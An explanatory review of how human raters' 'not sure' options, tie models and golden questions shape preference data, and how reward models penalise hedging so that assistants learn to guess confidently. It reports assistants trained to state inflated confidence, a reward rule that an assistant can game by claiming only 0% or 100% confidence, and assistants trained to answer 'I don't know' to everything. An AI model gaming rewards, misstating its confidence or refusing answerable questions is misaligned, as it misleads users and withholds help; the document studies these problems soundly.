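In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck and colleagues (2022) varied the design of a hate-speech labelling task. Half of the labellers had a "don't know" option. According to Eckman and colleagues, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. So few abstentions could hardly have shifted the distribution.

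The low figure suggests that labellers didn't use the option to escape work on a large scale. But "don't know" may not have saved them any work, since a labeller who isn't paying attention can click "hate speech" just as fast. Eckman and colleagues also point out that survey respondents learn to say "no" when "yes" brings up further questions. Raters might similarly avoid "not sure" if it opens a box asking for a reason, or prefer it if it lets them skip reading two long answers.

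Researchers can detect effort-saving abstention by checking whether people abstain more as they get tired. Krosnick and colleagues found such an increase in opinion surveys, but the later questions may have been harder. In labelling, researchers can rule this out by showing each person the items in random order. A 2026 course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) recommends random order for other reasons.

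Labellers can also flag a doubtful label instead of withholding it. For *CrossRE* (2022), Bassignana and Plank collected labels for the relations between people, organisations and other things named in a text, such as who founded what. The annotator, a linguist, could tick a box beside a label to mark it as uncertain. The linguist was less confident about the more technical texts, which covered natural science and AI. Eckman and colleagues report that models trained on the data did worse on the kinds of text with more flags.

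This match has at least two possible explanations: technical texts may be hard for both people and models, or the linguist may have made more mistakes labelling them, so that some correct predictions were marked wrong. Either way, the researchers learned from the flags where to look for problems, and they lost no labels. But with only one annotator, we can't tell whether another person would have flagged the same texts.

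Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio used abstentions as training data in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026). They showed 480 people images of digits and asked them to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were handwritten digits, and others were artificial blends of two digits. On average, 14% of the people who saw a handwritten image were unsure about at least one digit, compared with 42% for the blends.

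The researchers turned these responses into soft labels, which spread the probability over several digits instead of naming one. Suppose someone says "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9. If both responses count equally, that person's label is 50% for each digit. If "unsure" counts half as much, the label is 67% for 4 and 33% for 9. The image's final label is the average of the labels from about six people.

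Soft labels improved calibration on difficult images, made the results of repeated training runs more similar and somewhat improved accuracy. On images of handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one type of network got 69.8% right after training on majority votes, 73.7% with "unsure" at half weight and 74.7% at full weight. Full weight treats "unsure" exactly like "yes", so the gain in accuracy came from recording more than one possible digit, not from separating doubtful responses from confident ones.

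Pavlovic and colleagues also state, citing earlier work, that an "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing. Their own experiment couldn't test this because everyone had the option.

### Counting dots

A direct test needs questions with known answers and a comparison condition without the option. *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) had both. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pairs of images full of dots and chose the one with more. One image always had 300 dots and the other had 302 to 340. Each worker answered 40 questions with a "not sure" button and 40 without it, in random order, and had to guess if unsure when there was no button. The images disappeared after five seconds, and the worker then had three more seconds to respond. Each half had ten easy questions, with 300 dots against about 450, to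 help the researchers exclude careless workers. After exclusions, 235 people remained.

| Dots in the fuller image | Right without the button | Right with the button | "Not sure" | Wrong with the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 302 | 55% | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| 320 | 72% | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 340 | 86% | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| All 20 levels | 72% | 65% | 10% | 25% |

People used the button more often on harder questions, but not nearly often enough. With a difference of two dots, workers who had to choose were right 55% of the time, about what we would expect if one in ten could tell the images apart and the rest guessed. Yet only 14% said "not sure" when given the option. Most people who couldn't tell picked an image anyway, perhaps because they believed they had seen a difference. A "not sure" button therefore leaves many guesses in the data, even when there is no penalty for using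 it.

Workers who pressed the button sometimes knew more than they thought. Across all 20 levels, workers gave 931 "not sure" responses. Without the button, they gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones. If the button made no other difference, they would have been right on about 65% of the questions they marked "not sure". This rough estimate resembles the finding that quiz-takers on Mechanical Turk said "don't know" when they probably had the right answer.

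Jenadeleh and colleagues counted each "not sure" as half a right answer and half a wrong one, and fitted a smooth curve relating the number of extra dots to the share of right answers. The curve fitted the data well when raters had a "not sure" button, but without the button the data departed from it by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The rank correlation between the number of dots and the share of right answers was also higher with the button, at 0.87 compared with 0.83. Replacing a guess with a half removes some random noise, which may explain both improvements.

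The "not sure" button also raised the threshold at which people are right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty, from 25.2 extra dots to 27.1. The estimate became slightly less precise. People therefore appeared worse at counting dots when they could say "not sure". Counting only 50% of their "not sure" answers as correct would have this effect if they would otherwise have been right on 65% of those questions.

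The researchers also expected the button to make the task less tiring, but workers rated their overall workload the same in both versions. The median rating for mental demand, one of the six components, fell from 77.5 to 75 out of 100. This drop was statistically significant, but with six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about one in four.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

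Counting an undecided response as half a win for each side goes back to Gustav Fechner, a 19th-century pioneer of experimental research on perception, and is still common. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) uses it on data in which people markedly tended to answer "right" instead of "left". Splitting the undecided responses evenly at least keeps this bias out of them, whereas making undecided people guess would let it in.

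Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, used a simulation to test splitting "no preference" votes evenly between the two options. Their simulated observers said "no preference" whenever the difference they perceived was below a threshold that varied from one occasion to the next. Over 10,000 runs, allowing ties made the estimated differences more consistent but also too small, because some observers had chosen "no preference" when there was a real difference, and splitting their votes evenly erased it. This error outweighed the gain in consistency, so the guide recommends forcing a choice if the analysis cannot model ties.

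Rao and Kupper published such a model in 1967. It adds one number, $\theta$, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{\,r_A - r_B}}$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If $\theta = 1$, there are no ties and the formula is the same as before. A larger $\theta$ means raters need a bigger difference between the answers before they choose one. For two equally good answers, the chance of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is one third when $\theta = 2$.

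Suppose $\theta = 2$ and answer A's reward is 1 point higher than answer B's. Out of 1,000 raters, about 576 choose A, 155 choose B and 269 call it a tie. If the researchers fit the tie model to these counts, they recover the true gap of 1. If they drop the ties and use the ordinary formula, they estimate a gap of ln(576/155), or about 1.31. If they count each tie as half a win for each answer, A has 710.5 wins and B has 289.5, so the estimated gap is 0.90.

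| True gap | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated gap if ties dropped | Estimated gap if ties split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 16% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 2.52 | 1.83 |

Neither shortcut changes which answer gets the higher reward. If raters use ties the same way everywhere, the shortcuts mostly scale all the rewards up or down together, and developers can partly offset this by changing the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The bias is harder to correct when ties are much more common for some raters or topics than for others.

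The right way to treat ties also depends on why raters call them. In Roger Davidson's alternative model from 1970, the ratio of wins for A to wins for B is the same as if there were no ties, so dropping ties is harmless. Splitting them is worse than under Rao and Kupper's model. If equally good answers tie a third of the time, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.66. The two models predict similar numbers of ties (31% and 27% for that gap), so it would take a lot of data to tell which one describes a group of raters.

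Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk suggest collecting judgments on pairs of identical items to find out how readily people say "no preference". In Rao and Kupper's model, the share of these pairs called ties gives $\theta$ directly. If raters call 60% of them ties, $\theta$ is $(1 + 0.6)/(1 - 0.6)$, or 4.

Neither model is meant for raters who cannot judge. Both assume that ties become rarer as the gap between the answers grows, but a rater who has never heard of a person is equally unable to choose between two birthdays for them if the dates are a day apart or a century apart. Counting "cannot judge" as half a win for each answer has the same effect, on average, as picking the winner by coin toss. This weakens the signal from raters who know the answer, though it doesn't favour confident prose.

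### Training language models on ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied Rao and Kupper's model to language models. Most preference datasets force raters to choose. If raters pick at random when they see no difference, the result is on average the same as splitting the ties, so the ordinary formula underestimates the true gap. The researchers prove that it does so by at most

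$$\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}.$$

This limit is about 0.22 when $\theta = 2$ and 0.96 when $\theta = 5$. The second value is large for data where most reward gaps are only a point or two.

They then corrected for this shrinkage in Anthropic's published set of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference data without a separate reward model. With a very small model, the correction raised the share of human choices that the model predicted correctly from 53.3% to 60.4%. The higher figure is for $\theta = 5$, the best of the values they tried on the same test data, so it may be somewhat too high. They also trained a larger model with and without the correction. Two other language models, used as judges, preferred the corrected model's answers in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

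The Anthropic data contain no ties, so the researchers had the same two judges decide which pairs were equally good. Training with the tie formula worked better as the share of tied pairs in the training data grew. However, one judge called only 847 pairs ties (about 0.5% of the total) and the other 3,553 (about 2%). Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* called 18% of pairs "about the same", even though that study used pairs chosen to differ substantially. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a language model's ties are a poor substitute for people's.

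Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge that they lacked ties labelled by humans, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Measuring how a "not sure" option affects an assistant would require offering the option to a random half of the raters, training one assistant on each half's judgments, and comparing how often the two guess and abstain. Jenadeleh's and Beck's groups randomised the option but didn't train assistants, and Liu, Ge and Zhu trained models without randomising what human raters saw.

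### What dropping hard comparisons does

Raters abstain more on some kinds of question than on others, so dropping "cannot judge" responses changes the mix of questions in the data. Dropping them works well when all the comparisons concern the same kind of question.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for an assistant's honesty. Suppose raters compare an assistant's answer with "I don't know" on 500 easy questions, where the answer is right, and 500 obscure ones, where it is wrong. A well-informed rater would prefer the answer on every easy question and "I don't know" on every obscure one. The actual raters can judge 90% of the easy comparisons but only 10% of the obscure ones, and they mark the rest "not sure".

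| Treatment of "not sure" | Wins for answering | Wins for "I don't know" | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None needed, because raters know everything | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Drop | 450 | 50 | 2.20 in favour of answering |
| Count as half a win each | 700 | 300 | 0.85 in favour of answering |
| Drop, then weight by type of question | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Dropping the abstentions teaches the reward model that answering beats "I don't know" nine times out of ten, even though every rater in the example is honest and every recorded choice is correct. The table describes a reward model that can't tell easy questions from obscure ones. A model that could distinguish them perfectly would learn the right preference for each type, though it would have only 50 obscure examples to learn from. Real reward models are presumably somewhere in between.

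The last row uses a standard correction from survey research. Each obscure comparison that raters could judge counts ten times, for itself and the nine they couldn't, and each easy one counts 1.11 times. The correction requires researchers to record abstentions and question types, even if they don't train on them. It assumes that the obscure comparisons raters could judge resemble the others, which may not hold if, for example, raters could judge only those about people who have a Wikipedia page.

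Dropping easy comparisons can distort the results too. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, leaving out pairs that everyone agreed on made the estimated differences too small, because those were often the pairs with the largest differences.

### Raters who change their minds

Researchers sometimes drop comparisons because the raters' preferences seem weak. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer used facts about the participant's life and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

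| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 32% may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. The figures are also imprecise because there were only ten participants. The gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17 even if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent).

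If we ignore the middle option, a repeat rate of 68% has at least two explanations, which asking people twice can't distinguish. Raters may have a real preference on every pair and report it correctly 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or, much as in Converse's model of survey answers, they may have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. A "not sure" option could remove most of the noise in the second case, if raters noticed that they had no preference, but it would do little in the first, where they have preferences and sometimes misreport them.

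The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because those seemed more consistent. These made up 291 of the 821 usable judgments. The reward model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge.

How good the 72.8% is depends on why raters are inconsistent. By the same arithmetic, a repeat rate of 73.9% means that even a perfect model could predict only about 85% of strong choices if raters make occasional slips, and only about 74% if they toss coins on some pairs. The 72.8% also doesn't show how the model would do on the other two-thirds of the judgments. A deployed assistant has to answer those questions too, even if its users don't feel strongly about the answers.

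### Hidden test questions

Careless raters also give inconsistent answers. Shah and Zhou's payment scheme addresses this by mixing in test questions with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose such questions for preference data, where most comparisons have no agreed answer. In its model, a company pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing the test, and raters choose how hard to work.

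Raters who know how the bonus works can relax until they are just good enough to pass, which leaves the result partly to luck. Adding golden questions therefore helps less than it would if a rater's effort were fixed, when a few more would make the test almost certain to pass a good rater and fail a bad one. According to the researchers' formula, going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces the variance of the result by a factor of only about 4.5. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, and conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like all the others, so that raters can't save their effort for the test.

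To find golden questions, which have clear answers, the researchers picked the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about. They recruited 90 people to say which of two chatbot answers was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, including two golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both golden questions right. For half of the participants, the golden questions were unmarked. For the others, the same two questions included a sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select.

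| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other questions, among those who passed | Accuracy on other questions, among those who failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But there were only 45 people in each group and two golden questions per person, far fewer than the theory recommends. Someone who guessed at random would pass the hidden test a quarter of the time. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made people more careful.

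Choosing golden questions with a reward model poses a particular risk to honest abstention. If training has led the model to score confident prose higher, it may rate a wrong date above "I don't know" with high certainty. Raters who knew the date was wrong and chose "I don't know" would then lose their bonus. The researchers suggest that human experts check the selected questions, which would help if the experts look up the facts.

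Golden questions with clear answers also can't test whether raters abstain when they should, because a rater who always picks a side could pass every one. Researchers could add pairs that nobody can judge, such as two birthdays for a person who doesn't exist, much as survey researchers ask about invented organizations. Two copies of the same answer would test whether raters use the tie option. A rater who always chose "not sure" would pass on the pairs nobody can judge but fail on those with clear answers, so the bonus should depend on all three kinds of pair.

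## Audits of preference data and reward models: how an assistant's uncertainty is scored

Training on preference data gives an assistant a confidence threshold for answering, even if nobody chooses one. The threshold depends on how often raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" and how often they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Several research groups have audited raters' choices and the reward models trained on them to find out how both treat an assistant's uncertainty.

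### The threshold hidden in preference labels

Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80% of the time. If "I don't know" has a reward of 0, the log odds of these choices give a correct answer a Bradley–Terry reward of ln(95/5), or about 2.94, and a wrong one −ln(80/20), or about −1.39. The threshold formula then gives

$$\frac{0 - (-1.39)}{2.94 - (-1.39)} \approx 0.32.$$

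An assistant that maximizes this reward will answer whenever it is more than 32% sure.

If raters can't spot errors and prefer the wrong answer to "I don't know" 70% of the time, a wrong answer has a reward of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, compared with 0 for "I don't know". The assistant then always gets a higher expected reward for answering than for abstaining, even when it has no chance of being right.

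More accurate raters don't necessarily produce a high confidence threshold for answering. If raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer equally often, the threshold is 50%. It is also 50% if both rates are 99%. To raise the threshold to 75% while the first rate stays at 95%, raters would have to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer in 6,859 cases out of 6,860. The required rate is so high because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, so the reward model's estimate of the gap depends on how often raters disagree. A rater who thinks a wrong drug dose could kill someone records the same preference as one who finds it slightly worse than no answer.

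Developers could correct the threshold if they measured the average rewards on questions with known answers. In the first example, adding 1.86 to the reward of every abstention would raise the threshold from 32% to 75%.

These calculations assume that the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If it can only detect how obscure a question is, it will give the same reward to all answers to equally obscure questions. If a share $p$ of these answers are correct, raters in the first example prefer an answer to "I don't know" with probability $0.95p + 0.20(1-p)$, which is above one half when $p > 0.40$. The threshold therefore rises from 32% to 40%. The calculations also assume that every rater chooses one of the two responses, and dropping "not sure" labels would change the percentages.

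### How raters treat hedged and emphatic wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. The researchers searched them for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |

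Hedging and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts over emphatic ones slightly more often than the reverse. The raters were therefore biased against hedging but not in favour of emphasis.

Some of the preference against hedged answers may be good judgment. A hedge on an easy question makes an answer less useful, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Counting hedging phrases doesn't show whether the writer had reason to be unsure.

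The reward model's scores depended much more on wording. The researchers had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", and no city. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedges −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged phrases would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Nothing in the datasets suggests a preference that strong. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight tendency in its training data, but replies without an answer are unlike most of that data, so its scores for them may not be typical.

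Experiments by Hosking and colleagues give a more direct reason to worry about raters' judgment. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of the answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. If the researchers were right, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers. By the same calculation, they caught at most 9% of the faulty answers written to sound authoritative and at most 57% of those written to sound cautious. Errors are probably harder to notice in a summary or how-to guide than in a one-line reply.

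Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated (0.68). This could mean that raters reward an assertive tone, or that good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when both had the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

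### Rewards for stated confidence

An assistant can also state its confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high confidence scores regardless of the answer. They added a random confidence score to each answer in pairs from RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

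When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores. Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after training on human preferences. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the assistants' confidence scores varied before this training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

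They proposed two repairs. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with added confidence scores. It learns to prefer the high-confidence copy of an answer that raters chose, and the low-confidence copy of one they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the assistant's answer, has the reward model score what remains, and then adjusts the result:

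$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer alone, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.

| Reward for the answer alone | Adjusted reward at 90% confidence | Adjusted reward at 20% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| −1 | −2.6 | 0.2 |

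High confidence now raises the score of a good answer and lowers that of a bad one, but "good" means only that the reward model scores the answer highly. Neither repair needs an answer key, which makes both easier to apply. However, if the reward model overrates an answer that gives the wrong birthday, PPO-C gives the assistant extra reward for stating it confidently.

PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule, because the adjusted reward is linear in $s$. The assistant does best by claiming 100% confidence when its expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below, so it never gains by stating a confidence in between, such as 60%.

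The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3 8B, answering without written reasoning. "Standard" means ordinary RLHF. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Test | ECE: standard | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUC: standard | AUC: PPO-M | AUC: PPO-C |
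| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Both repairs reduced the calibration error on all four tests, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. But AUC fell about as often as it rose. The repairs mostly brought the assistant's confidence closer to its overall accuracy, without making it much better at recognizing which of its answers were wrong, which it needs to do to decide when to abstain. Results were better when the model wrote out its reasoning on the maths problems, where PPO-C cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.15 and raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.56, which is still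 low.

### Hedging right and wrong answers

Reward models should penalize some hedges, since a hedge on a correct answer makes it less useful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore set out an order that a reward model should follow if it is able to judge the question:

1. a correct answer
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer

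This order gives an assistant a reason to hedge only when it is unsure. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by $c$ points if the answer is right and raises it by $g$ points if the answer is wrong. Hedging then raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below $g/(c+g)$. With $c = 1$ and $g = 3$, the assistant should hedge when it is less than 75% sure. If the reward model scores hedged wrong answers below plain wrong ones, $g$ is negative and hedging never raises the expected reward.

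Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that led a public leaderboard, on more than 27,000 questions from four datasets. These covered school maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mix of reasoning tasks. The researchers hedged answers by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of them. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets, before and after a repair.

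| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
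| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

Before the repair, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa, which *Relying on the Unreliable* had audited, had the smallest drop, but its accuracy had little room to fall because it was right only about half the time even without hedges.

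The bias also varied by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer to the plain one on 5.6% of maths questions but 62.6% of general knowledge questions. An audit that covers one subject can therefore give the wrong impression of how a reward model treats hedging in others.

The repair works inside the reward model, which turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers before calculating the reward. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed this direction from the list $\mathbf{h}$ for each new answer:

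$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the list were just (3, 4) and the first number corresponded to hedging, the result would be (0, 4). The method requires no retraining and used 500 example questions from most of the datasets. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The repair partly removed the reward models' bias against hedging and made them somewhat more sensitive to whether a hedge was justified. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one 99.7% of the time on academic questions it could judge correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it misjudged. Afterward, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so it preferred the hedge mainly where it was unreliable. But the repaired models still chose the hedged version of a wrong answer only 46% to 70% of the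 time, when ideally they would almost always choose it.

Stated confidence was harder to repair. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could judge. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, probably because it also removed useful information. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. Developers would need to tune the repair for each reward model.

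Adding the same hedge to every answer makes the comparisons clean but artificial, since a real assistant might hedge one claim in a paragraph and state the rest plainly. A reward model that accepts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's September 10" may still give "I don't know" a low score, because the hedged response still contains an answer. The experiment did not train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so it doesn't measure whether such an assistant would hedge or abstain more often.

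### A written rule for abstention

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) studied real abstentions and decided in advance when they should be preferred. They used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An assistant had to answer from ten passages of a legal handbook. These included the passage with the answer in half of the cases; in the other half, the researchers had removed it and other passages on the same topic.

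Four language models wrote 2,400 responses, and another language model labelled them. The researchers then used a written rule to compare responses to the same question and passages. The rule ranked abstaining above answering if the passages did not contain the answer, and below it if they did. When the passages contained the answer, the rule ranked competing answers first by whether the passages supported them, then by whether they were correct, and then by whether they were complete.

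| What decided the comparison | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Passages lack the answer, so abstaining wins | 347 |
| Passages contain the answer, so answering wins | 610 |
| One answer is better supported, correct or more complete | 263 |
| Total | 1,220 |

The rule therefore penalizes both unsupported answers and unnecessary abstentions. It also makes honesty easy to check, because the researchers know which passages they removed. The labeller only had to decide whether a response was an abstention, and four language models agreed on this 99.9% of the time.

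The rule is flawed because it ranks even a wrong answer above an abstention when the passages contain the answer. An assistant that can't understand the relevant passage therefore does better by guessing than by saying so, however low its confidence. Ranking a wrong answer below an abstention would fix this.

Existing reward models did badly on abstention. ContextualJudgeBench, a general set of comparisons that also involve documents, has about 50 test pairs of each kind in the table below. The researchers used Ministral-8B, an ordinary language model, as a reward model, scoring each response by the probability the model assigned it. They then trained it with DPO on pairs from both the legal and the general collections.

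| Reward model | Prefers abstaining when the documents lack the answer | Prefers answering when they contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2% | 70% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 50% | 57% |
| Ministral-8B before training | 30% | 74% |
| Ministral-8B after training | 78% | 93% |

Training an assistant with Skywork-Reward-8B would give it almost no incentive to admit that its documents lack an answer. Training Ministral-8B on explicit comparisons improved its choices both when abstaining was right and when answering was right, so it didn't simply learn to prefer abstaining.

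On the legal questions, the abstentions that should win averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words), while the answers they should beat averaged 104, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring short responses. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. The researchers then used a language model to lengthen the short responses. Training on these rewritten pairs and the general ones raised accuracy to 84.9%.

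This improvement is harder to interpret than the general results. The test pairs had been rewritten in the same way, so the model may have learned to recognize the style of the rewriting. In pairs where answering should be preferred, the rewriting also replaced short abstentions with invented answers, so these pairs train a reward model to reject invented answers but no longer to reject needless abstention. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether an assistant trained with their reward models gives better answers. They also used language models instead of legal experts to label the responses.

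### Fact-checking and instructions for raters

The same rule could guide human raters if they saw the documents. For questions without documents, raters need another way to spot errors. Suppose again that raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and that those who don't recognize an error prefer the wrong answer to "I don't know" 70% of the time. The threshold then depends on how many raters recognize the error and choose "I don't know".

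| Raters who recognize the error | Raters who choose "I don't know" over the wrong answer | Resulting threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 44% | None, because abstaining never pays |
| 50% | 65% | 17% |
| 70% | 79% | 31% |
| 90% | 93% | 47% |

Abstaining can score better than answering only if at least 29% of raters recognize an error. Helping raters check facts could therefore make a large difference, but telling them to check may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were told to and still missed most errors. Showing raters the correct answer, as Sun and colleagues did, removes the need to search, although developers who have the correct answers can also calculate rewards directly from them.

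Checklists may make raters care more about the errors they notice. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from people who had first marked specific errors with scores from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. But general impressions still affected how people marked errors. Crowdworkers marked a response as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although they had been told to judge its facts independently of the request.

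Instructions can also tell raters how to treat uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a guide for scoring how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The guide puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that contain mistakes but identify precisely where they may be wrong. This is more specific than the instruction to reward "epistemic humility" that may have led InstructGPT to hedge on easy questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty, but did not test this. It also warns that swapping the labels on existing comparisons could introduce new biases. Neither better instructions nor training would be enough for raters who don't know the correct answer, such as a person's birthday, because they can't judge whether an assistant's confidence matches its correctness.

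## Training experiments: rewarding the assistant for saying it does not know

Researchers who have an answer key can train an assistant to abstain without asking raters to judge its answers. A program or another language model compares each response with the key, so raters' preference for confident prose doesn't affect the reward. Some assistants trained this way gave far fewer wrong answers, but others learned to say "I don't know" to everything.

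### Teaching abstention by example

The first methods trained models to imitate example answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) asks a model questions with known answers, then trains it to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to the rest. In tests on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the tuned models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything.

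*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) compared this kind of training with an instruction to abstain when unsure. With the instruction, 66.93% of responses were truthful, meaning they were right answers or justified abstentions. Training on examples raised this to 74.75%, but the model also stopped answering some questions it knew. The researchers then tried preference pairs based on what the model knew. The pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer on questions the model couldn't answer, and the right answer above "I don't know" on questions it could. The model went back to answering some of the questions it had stopped answering, but the share of truthful responses fell below 74.75%.

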